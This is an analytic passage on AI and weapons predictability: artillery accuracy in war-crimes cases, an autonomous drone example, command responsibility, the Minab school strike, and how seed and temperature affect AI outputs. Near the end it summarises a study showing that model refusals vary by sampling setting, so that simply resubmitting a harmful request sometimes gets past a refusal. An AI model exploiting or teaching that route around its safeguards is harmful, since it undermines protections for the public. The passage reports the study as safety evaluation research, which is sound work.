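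Whether the same impacts suggest unlawful targeting can depend on the weapon's CEP. According to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, Judge Carmel Agius pointed out in his dissent that at least 900 projectiles fell on Knin and at least 50 landed 300 to 700 metres from the nearest military target. Suppose the troops had aimed all 900 at fixed military targets. Under the CEP formula, a CEP of 75 metres, roughly in line with Rajčić's figure, gives an expected number of about 0.01 landing more than 300 metres away, so 50 such impacts would be strong evidence that the troops had aimed at something else. With a CEP of 150 metres, the expected number would be 56.

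Even a CEP of 150 metres wouldn't plausibly explain an impact 700 metres away. The majority thought that shells landing that far away might have been aimed at moving vehicles, because the trial judges had acknowledged that military vehicles were passing through Knin.

The appeal judges said in a footnote that they weren't deciding whether it would be lawful to use weapons with a particular range of error in a particular setting. *Gotovina* therefore sets no standard for how accurate a weapon must be, but it does show that a court needs evidence about the particular weapon, distance and conditions.

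Uncertainty about accuracy helped Gotovina because prosecutors have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. Before an attack, the same uncertainty is a reason for caution, so a commander who doesn't know whether the CEP is 75 or 150 metres should consider what will happen if it is 150. An army that never measures how often its AI weapon makes mistakes may be taking an unlawful risk that prosecutors later have trouble proving.

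### When nobody can state the spread

Suppose a drone searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds without human approval. In forest tests, it mistook 1 in 1,000 civilian trucks for tanks. The army now wants to use it in a desert. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) uses a similar example to illustrate failures that gaps in testing can hide. In that example, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in the desert.

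Moving a gun to the desert would also change its accuracy, but gunners know which conditions matter and roughly how much. Konings could list muzzle velocity, wind speed, air temperature and air density, and give a range in metres for their effects. Nobody has an equivalent list for the drone. It might have learned to recognise tanks partly by the trees around them, as the wolf classifier relied on snow, or it might be confused by the way sand reflects heat.

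#### Technical and operational predictability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two senses in which a military AI system can be predictable. *Technical predictability* is how closely the system's performance in use matches its performance in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. *Operational predictability* is how well people can anticipate the system's individual actions.

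Holland Michel illustrates the difference with a drone that maps a network of tunnels. The drone may work exactly as it did in tests, but its operators don't know what is in the tunnels, so they can't predict which way it will turn.

Sampling randomness differs from both technical and operational unpredictability. A deterministic drone can be operationally unpredictable because nobody knows what it will encounter. Distributional unpredictability is mainly a technical problem in Holland Michel's sense. An Orkan rocket is technically predictable despite its huge error, because that error is much the same from one firing to the next under the same conditions.

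The tank-hunting drone will always have some operational unpredictability, because its purpose is to find targets whose positions its operators don't know. That may be acceptable in the forest, where a commander can estimate the number of civilian trucks in the area and multiply it by the tested failure rate, but in the desert the failure rate is also unknown.

The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating between targets if nobody can explain its results. A tested failure rate could support the conclusion that it can, just as gunners don't need to explain why a particular shell landed 40 metres to the left. But an explanation helps when conditions change. Gunners can calculate how wind will affect a shell because they understand the cause, while someone who can't explain how a drone recognises tanks has little basis for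 predicting what it will do in the desert if it was tested elsewhere.

#### Not knowing the rate

As with the hospital's untested labels, not knowing the failure rate is no reason to assume that it is low. Suppose there are 20 civilian trucks in the area. At the forest rate, the commander should expect the drone to destroy 0.02 of a truck, or one truck in 50 such missions. If the commander thinks there is a 10% chance that the drone mistakes half of all desert trucks for tanks, the expected number is

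0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 10 ≈ 1

This is about 50 times the number that the test results suggest. Proportionality concerns harm that "may be expected", so a reasonable commander would have to consider the higher figure.

The commander can reduce the risk by testing the drone on desert vehicles, restricting it to an area without civilian traffic, or having a person approve each strike. If none of these precautions is feasible and the commander has no sound basis for limiting the harm, the attack would probably be unlawful.

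#### Reviewing a weapon that may change

Weapons reviewers face the same problem earlier. For a rocket, they can examine how error varies with range and set a maximum distance. For the drone, they could approve use in forests and require new tests before use elsewhere. They would also need to review the drone again after a software update, since a new model could make different mistakes even in the forest.

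Such restrictions are useful only if the army can tell when it has left the tested conditions. A change from forest to desert is obvious, but new camouflage or an unusual civilian truck may not be. Kuntz (2025) argues that the US Defense Department doesn't seem to be developing the tools it needs to systematically assess, let alone predict, the accuracy of AI-enabled weapons. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) warns that poor or biased data can lead to unpredictable results and violations of international law.

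### A misclassified target is not a near miss

An AI system's random errors are in some ways like a weapon's dispersion. If the drone's software samples its answers, its developer can measure how often it calls a truck a tank under stated conditions. A commander can then plan around that failure rate, much as a gunner plans around a CEP. *Martić* supports the comparison up to a point, because uncertainty about where each rocket would land didn't make the civilian deaths unforeseeable.

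But a commander can't tell from a failure rate where the danger is. The risk from artillery scatter falls quickly with distance from the aim point, so the commander can draw a circle on a map and look for houses inside it. A drone that mistakes a truck for a tank will fly to the truck and hit it accurately, even if the nearest tank is ten kilometres away. No setting can confine such errors to the area around a real tank, because mistaking one type of object for another doesn't depend on how close together they are.

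Human planners can make the same kind of mistake. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because planners had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The bombs landed where the planners had intended, so their CEP did not measure this danger, and more accurate bombs would still have hit the embassy.

To protect civilians from a tank-hunting drone, the commander needs to know which civilian objects the drone's model could mistake for tanks. These may be quite different from the objects a person would mistake for tanks. A commander might expect the model to confuse a tractor under a tarpaulin with a tank, but some errors look absurd to people, as when the image classifier mistook a school bus for an ostrich.

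#### How the legal question changes

If a shell aimed at a tank kills a civilian nearby, the law treats the death as incidental harm and compares it with the advantage of destroying the tank. If a drone destroys a civilian truck that it took for a tank, the strike brings no military advantage, so the more relevant question is whether the attackers did everything feasible to verify the target.

An army could reply that the whole mission is one attack and the expected loss of trucks is incidental harm. It could then weigh the expected number of trucks against the value of the tanks the drone will destroy, as in the desert calculation. This comparison is a reasonable way to decide whether to launch the mission at all. But Article 57 requires verification as well as proportionality, so a good ratio of tanks to trucks wouldn't excuse skipping a feasible check.

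As in the hospital example, the useful checks depend on the type of error. Running the software again on the same image could catch an error caused by random sampling, but if the model always misclassifies this kind of truck as a tank, the army would need a person or a different kind of sensor to catch the error.

#### Errors that repeat

Errors in classification can also be much more closely linked than errors in artillery. Suppose an army launches 50 drones and each encounters one civilian bus. If the errors are independent and each drone has a 2% chance of attacking its bus, the expected number of buses hit is one, and the chance of five or more is about 1 in 300.

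In the other case, there is a 2% chance that the model always mistakes this type of bus for a troop carrier. The expected number of buses hit is again one, but the drones will hit either none or all 50.

The expected harm is the same, so a simple proportionality calculation gives the same result in both cases, but the best precautions differ. In the second case, the army could send one drone first and examine what it attacks, because one mistake would be strong evidence about the other 49. Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. A commander who learns that the first drone hit a bus would have good reason to recall the rest, but could do so only if someone is watching and the drones can still receive orders.

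Artillery can have shared errors too. If a crew uses the wrong wind speed, every shell may land on the same side of the target. Observers can see this and correct the aim after the first few shots. A misclassification may be harder to notice, because a burning bus and a burning troop carrier can look similar from the air.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed weapons like the drone for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. The talks take place in a group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS). Its working draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The Orkan would fall outside this description because its crew chose its targets.

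#### The ICRC's position

Since 2021, the ICRC has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. It wants states to prohibit those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It wants them to restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they operate.

In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) highlights two provisions in the experts' July draft. Paragraph 32 would prohibit using these weapons where their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Paragraph 39(c) would require predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a September draft and a final report, so the wording may have changed.

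Paragraph 32 is close to existing law, because Article 51 already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit as the protocol requires. The draft makes clear that an attacker must also be able to anticipate those effects. To use the drone in the desert, the army would need some evidence of how it performs there, not just a failure rate measured in forests.

The predictability requirement could have more effect, depending on what "predictability" means. Strict operational predictability would rule out any weapon that chooses a target its user didn't specify, which includes nearly all the weapons under discussion. If the rule required only technical predictability, an Orkan-like weapon could satisfy it by being reliably inaccurate. A workable rule has to cover both the system's performance and the surroundings where people use it.

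#### The November 2026 review conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Decisions require consensus among the 128 parties, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. They instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide later whether it should be binding.

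Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. The United States, by contrast, preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Most participating governments held that the laws of war weren't designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a protocol or were open to negotiating one.

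The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Russia is right that existing law applies. An army that sent the drone into the desert without testing, limiting or supervising it could violate the rules on precautions, and perhaps also those on distinction and proportionality.

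It is less clear that existing law is enough. The prosecution in *Martić* could rely on an expert who stated how far the rockets scatter, while the prosecution in *Gotovina* failed partly because the judges had no reliable figure. For an AI weapon in new surroundings, such a figure may not exist. A treaty requiring armies to gather evidence of a weapon's predictability before an attack would make it harder for them to benefit from not having gathered it.

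The requirement would still need a standard. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, an article introducing Holland Michel's report, says that states haven't made clear what levels of predictability are appropriate or how to measure and enforce them. According to *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, one of his five recommendations was to develop standardised metrics for grading predictability. A CEP works because engineers agree on what it measures and can test for it. A comparable figure for the drone would have to specify the surroundings, the civilian objects present and the software version, and it still would not cover any surroundings the testers had left out.

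## What a commander knew or should have known

Suppose the army sends its tank-hunting drone into the desert, and the drone destroys a civilian bus. Prosecutors could charge the general in command with personally committing a war crime by ordering an unlawful attack, or with command responsibility for a subordinate's crime. The second charge can succeed with much less proof of what the general knew.

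Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, list the three main elements of command responsibility under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC):

- The superior had *effective control* over subordinates, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish their crimes.
- The superior knew or should have known that the subordinates were committing crimes or about to do so.
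- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.

Article 28 also requires that the crimes result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control. Judges disagree about how close this link has to be, and the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) didn't require one.

### Can a machine be a subordinate?

All three elements of command responsibility assume that subordinates commit crimes. A drone is a weapon that no court can try, so the doctrine arguably doesn't apply to its mistakes.

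Buchan and Tsagourias think it can. They write about cyber weapons that choose their own targets, but most of their reasoning would also cover the drone. Soldiers make their own decisions within a system of orders, supervision and correction. A commander can control an autonomous weapon similarly, through technical means such as limiting its targets and area, monitoring it and switching it off. In *Bemba* (2016), ICC judges listed signs of effective control, including the power to give orders and to withdraw forces. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that most of the list fits such weapons. They accept that control becomes doubtful if a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene or can't communicate with its operators.

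They also argue that a commander can be responsible even if the weapon has no guilty mind. In their view, command responsibility punishes commanders for neglecting their own duty, so it is enough that the weapon does something the law prohibits, such as attacking civilians. They compare the weapon to a mentally ill soldier who kills civilians. The soldier may not be guilty of a crime, but a commander who could have prevented the killings and didn't is still responsible.

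Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, disagrees on both points. Commanders can restrict, replace and withdraw any weapon, but that doesn't make a rifle a subordinate. They also can't punish a drone or hand it over to prosecutors, and Spadaro concludes that a commander who can never carry out these duties doesn't have effective control in the legal sense. The mentally ill soldier is an exception, because people can normally form criminal intent and machines never can.

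The point about punishment isn't decisive, because Buchan and Tsagourias can reply that Article 28 refers to repressing crimes, which a commander can do by repairing or grounding the drone. But Spadaro gives the better account of whether current law requires a crime. According to a leading commentary that Spadaro cites, most scholars and judges think that Article 28 makes superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes, not just for neglecting a duty. Spadaro also opposes changing the law, because a broader doctrine could make people criminals merely for being nominally in charge.

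*Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes both views without choosing between them. But it points out that treating a weapon as a subordinate conflicts with principles states agreed on in 2019, which warn against treating such weapons as if they were human. The report concludes that states need to clarify what intent, knowledge and care they expect from everyone involved, including developers and commanders.

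On Spadaro's view, the general can be held responsible only if a human subordinate, such as the captain who launched the drone, committed a crime. If the attack on the bus came as a complete surprise, the captain probably lacked the necessary intent, so the general isn't responsible either. Spadaro accepts that a first malfunction may therefore leave nobody criminally liable, but it puts both officers on notice. If the captain later commits a crime by using the drone again, the general could be liable for not preventing it. The general's duty to prevent it might have included grounding the drone until engineers fixed it.

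### Three tests of knowledge

A general who actually knew about a subordinate's crimes satisfies every version of the test. The versions differ when the general claims not to have known:

| Source | Wording | What prosecutors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86(2) | "had information which should have enabled them to conclude" | The superior had information pointing to the crimes |
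| ICTY Statute, Article 7(3) | "had reason to know" | Information available to the superior gave notice of possible crimes |
| Rome Statute, Article 28(a) | "should have known" | A reasonable commander would have found out |

The leading case on the ICTY's test is the *Čelebići* appeal (2001), about a Bosnian prison camp where guards killed and tortured detainees. The prosecution argued that a superior who had no information could still be liable for failing to look for it. The appeal judges rejected this, but held that general information is enough and that it only has to be available to the superior, who need not have read it. Their example was a commander who hears that some soldiers are violent or unstable, or were drinking before a mission. The judges drew on Article 86(2), so the first two tests are much the same in practice.

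*Strugar* (2008) shows how this works for a risk of future crimes. Forces under Pavle Strugar, a general in the Yugoslav army, shelled the Old Town of Dubrovnik in December 1991. The trial judges had required knowledge of a strong risk of unlawful shelling. The appeal judges held that information alarming enough to justify further inquiry was sufficient. Strugar had such information before the attack began, because he knew that his forces had shelled the Old Town in the previous two months.

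The Rome Statute's test appears to go further. In a 2009 decision in *Bemba*, ICC pre-trial judges held that "should have known" gives commanders an active duty to find out what their troops are doing, even if they have received no information about crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias describe this as a negligence standard. But the decision has limited authority, because the trial judges who convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 didn't address the issue and the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 for other reasons.

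The stricter test also applies only to military commanders and people who effectively act as commanders. Under Article 28(b), prosecutors must show that a civilian superior knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. A civilian official who never asked about the drone's test results would therefore be legally safer than a general who did the same.

### Failure rates and untested conditions

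These differences suggest that a reported failure rate for an AI weapon puts a commander on notice under all three tests, while untested conditions matter mainly under the Rome Statute, because only that test includes a duty to inquire.

#### When a failure rate gives notice

The first half of the rule is mostly right. A report that the drone mistakes 1 in 50 civilian vehicles for tanks seems at least as informative as a rumour that some soldiers have been drinking. Buchan and Tsagourias similarly think a commander should have known that crimes might follow if a cyber weapon mistook a civilian network for a military one during an exercise, or if a technical report showed that its software was defective.

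But command responsibility concerns crimes, and a failure rate measures only errors. If the captain uses the drone only where there is little civilian traffic and has someone check each target, the remaining errors are probably accidents. The general would have notice of a possible crime if the general learned that the captain had stopped having targets checked or had begun sending the drone to places full of buses. The general could then tell from the failure rate how dangerous that was.

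The general must also have access to the information. If the manufacturer measured the rate but never told the army, the report does not count as notice under the first two tests. Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors could argue that a reasonable commander would have asked for the information.

#### When missing tests give notice

The second half of the rule is less convincing, because a general may already know that the conditions are untested. Suppose the general has a report showing that engineers tested the drone only in forests, and then orders the captain to use it in a desert. The general doesn't need to inquire to see the problem. The ICRC's commentary on Article 86 mentions troops' level of training as one thing that can help put a superior on notice, and a drone tested only in forests is a bit like a unit trained only for forests.

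Written limits on a weapon's use strengthen the case against a commander. Bo and colleagues note that a weapons review can lead to a manual describing lawful and unlawful uses. If an officer ignores the manual, prosecutors can use that as evidence of intent or knowledge.

The result under each test therefore depends on what information the general had:

| Information available to the general | First two tests | Rome Statute |
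|---|---|---|
| A report of frequent errors in the same conditions | Notice | Notice |
| A report of forest tests only, and a plan to use the drone in a desert | Probably notice | Notice |
| No report, although the manufacturer would have supplied one on request | Probably no notice | Should probably have known |
| No report, and no reasonable inquiry would have revealed the danger | No notice | No liability |

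In every row, prosecutors must still prove that the captain committed a crime. The duty to inquire makes the biggest difference in the third row.

Buchan and Tsagourias say it may be unreasonable to expect commanders to know every variable that could affect a highly autonomous weapon, but they also say that reasonable commanders wouldn't use a weapon in an environment where they haven't tested it. These positions are compatible if a commander doesn't have to predict the weapon's exact behaviour but needs some evidence that it will be safe enough. A general who had tested the drone thoroughly in the desert could then have a defence if it failed because of a strange reflection that nobody had thought of.

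#### What the commander must do next

A commander who has notice that a weapon makes mistakes must take necessary and reasonable measures, but doesn't have to ground every such weapon. The measures could include training the crew, requiring human approval or limiting where a drone flies. Buchan and Tsagourias add installing an available software update that makes a weapon better at telling civilian targets from military ones. They expect commanders to examine a weapon's reports critically, but not to check every line of code. A commander who examines the reports critically and reasonably reaches the wrong conclusion isn't liable.

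### The commander's own liability

Prosecutors don't need to prove that a subordinate committed a crime if they can show that the commander's own order was a war crime, but the mental element is then harder to prove.

Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, it is a war crime to wilfully make civilians the object of an attack that causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's commentary says "wilfully" includes recklessness, which it describes as accepting the possibility of a result without being certain of it. Ordinary negligence isn't enough. ICTY judges took a similar view, and in *Martić* they inferred an attack on civilians partly from the inaccuracy of the rockets used.

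The Rome Statute is stricter. Article 8 covers *intentionally* directing attacks against civilians, and Article 30 sets the general rule on intent. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In *Katanga* (2014), the trial judges said such awareness means finding it "nigh on impossible" to imagine the consequence not occurring. The appeal judges in *Lubanga* (2014) similarly required virtual certainty.

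If the general launches the drone without a good reason, despite thinking there is a 30% chance that it will attack a bus, that may be reckless, but 30% is far from virtual certainty. Bo and colleagues report that many scholars think Article 30 excludes recklessness, although some argue that "intentionally" in Article 8 has its own, wider meaning.

#### A thousand strikes

The result is less obvious when a commander orders many strikes. Suppose a general approves 1,000 strikes on targets chosen with the help of an AI system. From earlier operations, the general knows that 2% of such targets turn out to be civilian, and the errors are independent.

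Although each strike has a 98% chance of hitting a military target, the expected number of civilian targets across 1,000 strikes is 20, and the actual number will probably be between 12 and 29. The chance that there are none is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 600 million.

The general is virtually certain that some of the 1,000 strikes will hit civilian targets, but far from certain that any particular strike will. Whether the general meets the standard of virtual certainty therefore depends on whether a court considers the strikes together or separately.

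It seems more natural to consider the strikes separately if the general decides on each one as new information comes in. If they were considered together, a commander could become a war criminal just by fighting for long enough, which is the same problem that statistical knowledge raises for the hospital. Considering the strikes together is more plausible if the general signs a single order for the whole list, because then there is only one decision to judge.

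Even so, virtual certainty about the total wouldn't prove the general intended to attack civilians. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* requires that the perpetrator intended civilians to be the object of the attack. The general believes each target is probably military and doesn't know which 20 are not. That differs from bombing a particular building while knowing it is a school.

Another charge under the Rome Statute is launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm that is *clearly excessive* compared with the expected military advantage. The total matters more for this charge, at least if a court treats the whole operation as one attack. But prosecutors would have to show that the general knew the harm would be clearly excessive, and the number of errors isn't enough to show that. The court would also need to know whether the 20 errors would hit empty warehouses or schools,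 and what the other 980 strikes would achieve.

Recklessness fits the example better, because it concerns whether the general was justified in taking a known risk. Suppose a second analyst could spend half an hour on each target and would catch 15 of the 20 errors. The checks would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. The general would have trouble explaining why nobody did them if the army had been planning the operation for weeks, but might have a good explanation if the army was already under attack.

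#### When the errors are concentrated

The same 2% error rate could come from a small group of targets with old information. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 targets rely on information more than five years old, and half of those 40 are now civilian. The other 960 are correct. There are again 20 errors, but the chance of error is 50% for each of the 40 targets with old information and zero for the rest.

Analysts could check the 40 old records in 20 hours. A general who knew about the pattern and ordered the strikes without checking would have a much weaker excuse than one who faced a 2% risk on every target. But a 50% chance that a particular target is civilian is still well below the virtual certainty required under Article 30, so even the first general could escape conviction at the ICC.

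### The Minab school strike

Reports of outdated data are central to the dispute over a strike on a school in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, the strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Most of the people killed were children. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 165, while Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gives at least 175.

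The US military investigated the strike but had not published its findings by mid-October 2026. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, cites Bloomberg reports that Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, and that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections. When the article appeared on 15 October, the government still had not admitted carrying out the strike. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that lawmakers demanded the findings in July.

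#### What news organisations have reported

Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from unnamed officials and other people familiar with the case. In March, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the initial investigation pointed to the US military and that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. According to Military Times, sources told CNN that US Central Command had based the coordinates on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that didn't show the school.

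The military had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but did so in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database.

In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the internal review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) summarises the findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates them, since AI was only one of several causes.

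#### What is disputed

AI's role in the school strike remains contested. The military used Maven, a Palantir system that combines intelligence data and helps choose targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. These reports do not prove that either system selected the school, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people instead.

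The two governments also disagree about intent. The Jerusalem Post's *Senators demand Pentagon release Iran school strike investigation findings* reports that Iranian officials call the strike a war crime, while the United States says it never intentionally targets civilians. Members of Congress have asked whether a person verified the target, but the military has not publicly answered.

#### How the knowledge tests would apply

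If the reports about old data are right, sampling randomness had little to do with the strike. Any system or analyst relying on the same database entry could have made the same mistake, however often they repeated the work. As in the case of the hospital ward that diluted a drug without changing the label, the right answer changed when the building became a school, but the database entry did not. AI could still have contributed if it produced targets faster than people could check them.

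The 2019 warning shows that someone in the American military system had relevant information, but it does not show that a commander did. Under *Čelebići*, the information must at least be available to the superior, and a note in an unconnected tool may not meet that standard. A commander who had been told that many entries were years old and that nobody had rechecked them would be in a different position, even without knowing about this school. Under the Rome Statute's test, prosecutors could also argue that a reasonable commander would have asked how old the data were before approving the strikes.

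Command responsibility would still require a crime by a subordinate. If everyone involved believed that the building was a naval facility, they didn't intend to attack civilians. Prosecutors might try to prove recklessness if someone knew that the entry was unreliable and approved the strike anyway. That argument would face legal as well as factual obstacles, because neither the United States nor Iran has ratified Additional Protocol I or the Rome Statute.

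Bo and colleagues explain that failing to take precautions in an attack can make a state responsible for violating the laws of war, even though the failure is not in itself a war crime. They also note that ordinary American laws on negligent killing could cover some conduct during a conflict, so an American court could in principle punish carelessness that the ICC could not.

According to The Decoder, Claude and Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has published a real error rate for them, so it would be wrong to apply the invented 2% rate. To judge what commanders knew, a court would need the age of the data behind each target, the number of targets that someone rechecked, and any warnings that reached the people who approved the strikes.

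## What a fixed seed or zero temperature assures

A supplier might try to reassure the hospital by fixing the assistant's seed or setting its temperature to zero, so that the same prescription always produces the same output. This would make the assistant seem predictable, and therefore safe.

Failure B is a counterexample. The assistant already returns 20 millilitres every time it reads a 2% label, but nobody could have known this until someone tried such a label. After that, anyone could predict the next overdose, and it would do just as much harm.

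A deterministic program can be very hard to predict. Cryptographers rely on this when they use hash functions, which turn any text into a string of digits. The same text always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one, which nobody can predict without running the program. Similarly, with a fixed seed or zero temperature, the hospital knows that the assistant will repeat its answer if given the same prompt, but not how it will answer a new one.

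### Scattered and concentrated failures

Suppose the hospital's prescriptions come in 10,000 types, each a particular dose of a particular drug. Nurses use the assistant 100 times on each type, and every type has a 0.1% chance of a wrong dose. This rate is much higher than in failure A, to keep the numbers simple. Over the million uses, the hospital should expect 1,000 wrong doses.

If the software makes a new random draw for each use, the failures are scattered across about 950 types, most of which have exactly one failure.

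Now suppose the software makes one random draw for each type and reuses it every time. Each type has a 0.1% chance of getting a bad draw, so about 10 types do. Those 10 fail on all 100 uses, and the other 9,990 never fail. The expected total is again 1,000 failures.

| | New draw for each use | One fixed draw per type |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Types with at least one failure | about 950 | about 10 |
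| Likely range for the total | 940 to 1,060 | 400 to 1,700 |
| Failures that an identical second run would expose | almost all | none |

Fixing the draw makes the assistant no safer on average, and it makes the total number of overdoses less certain because that number now depends on only a handful of draws. It also concentrates the harm on certain patients. A patient who needs the same dose 100 times has about a 10% chance of at least one overdose if each answer is drawn anew, but a 0.1% chance of 100 overdoses if the draw is fixed.

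With fixed draws, people can find the failures and remove them. Testers who run each type once will find all 10 bad types, and the hospital can then block them. With new draws, the same test would also find about 10 failures, but they would be almost no help in predicting which prescriptions will fail next.

Fixed draws also help staff who are watching for errors. If staff block any type that has caused three overdoses, fixed draws produce about 30 overdoses in total instead of about 1,000. With new draws, only one or two types would ever reach three, so the rule would prevent almost no overdoses.

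The example assumes that each type gets an independent draw. This may not hold if an operator uses the same seed for everything, because the generator then starts with the same random number for every prescription. In the worst case, the same small range of numbers between 0 and 1 produces the wrong answer for all 10,000 types. There is then a 99.9% chance that nothing fails and a 0.1% chance that everything does. The expected total is still 1,000, but good results on a few types don't show that the rest had independent draws.

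### Why greedy decoding is different

Greedy decoding also gives one fixed answer per type, but it doesn't choose that answer at random. If the assistant's answer is a single token, greedy decoding is wrong every time when a wrong token is the most probable one, and never wrong otherwise. Its effect therefore depends on how the 0.1% average is made up:

| Where the risk lies | Expected failures with sampling | Failures with greedy decoding |
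|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 types have a 0.1% chance of the wrong answer | 1,000 | 0 |
| 25 types have a 40% chance, the rest none | 1,000 | 0 |
| 15 types have a two-thirds chance, the rest none | 1,000 | 1,500 |

In the last row, the most likely answer is wrong for 15 types. Greedy decoding therefore always gets these types wrong, while sampling would get them right a third of the time.

Greedy decoding can also raise the risk when the right answer is more probable overall. It picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always lead to the most probable final answer. Suppose the assistant writes out its working and can begin in three ways. One has a 40% probability and always leads to a wrong dose, while the other two have 30% each and always lead to the right one. Sampling gives the right dose 60% of the time, but greedy decoding always takes the 40% opening and gives a wrong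 dose. A vote among enough sampled answers would usually be right.

Greedy decoding is a good choice for failure A, where the odds favor the right answer by 100,000 to 1. For an assistant that reasons at length, the supplier would have to test it with and without greedy decoding to find out which is safer.

### Refusals at different temperatures

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how temperature and seed affect whether models refuse harmful requests. Four models, each with 7 to 12 billion weights, responded to 876 requests in 20 configurations (four temperatures with five seeds each), giving 70,080 responses. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, classified each response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance.

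Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one of these labels across the 20 configurations. The table shows how often the label changed when only the seed did:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
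| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Some of these changes were minor. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the share of requests that changed label, averaged over all 20 configurations, fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

The text itself often varied at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding doesn't use the seed. Larsen's servers ran without any deterministic settings. Qwen 2.5 gave the same response with all five seeds for only 17.6% of requests, compared with 73.4% for Llama. The judge also gave different labels to identical responses for 9 of the 154 requests where Qwen's five responses matched, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 changes at temperature zero came from the judge.

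Lower temperatures made the models more consistent, but not more likely to refuse. Average compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen warns that this may not mean the models were safer, because text sampled at a high temperature can be too incoherent to help anyone. The more consistent models were not necessarily safer either. Gemma 3 was the most consistent but refused the smallest share of requests (78.5%), while Qwen 3 refused the most (92.5%) and was among the least consistent.

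Variation also helps people who keep trying. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of request and model, at least one of the 20 responses complied. Larsen calculated that for half of those combinations, a user would need about two attempts or fewer on average. If refusals were repeatable, resubmitting the same request would not get around them, though rewording it could still work.

For Llama, one greedy run agreed with the majority of five greedy runs on 98.7% of requests. The equivalent figure at temperature 1 was 90.3%. A different judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the responses for this comparison. A tester who uses greedy decoding can therefore expect a second greedy test to give much the same result, but this consistency is not evidence of what the model will do for a customer who turns sampling on.

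Larsen tested only small models and plain requests, without the tricks attackers use to get around refusals. Today's leading models could be either more stable or less stable than the ones tested.

### What one deterministic run can hide

Joshi and colleagues argue that testing safety with greedy decoding creates an "illusion of robustness". If a model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to a request, 16 sampled runs have about a 15% chance of producing at least one. If the model's greedy answer is harmless, testers who use greedy decoding will never see a harmful one, however often they repeat the request.

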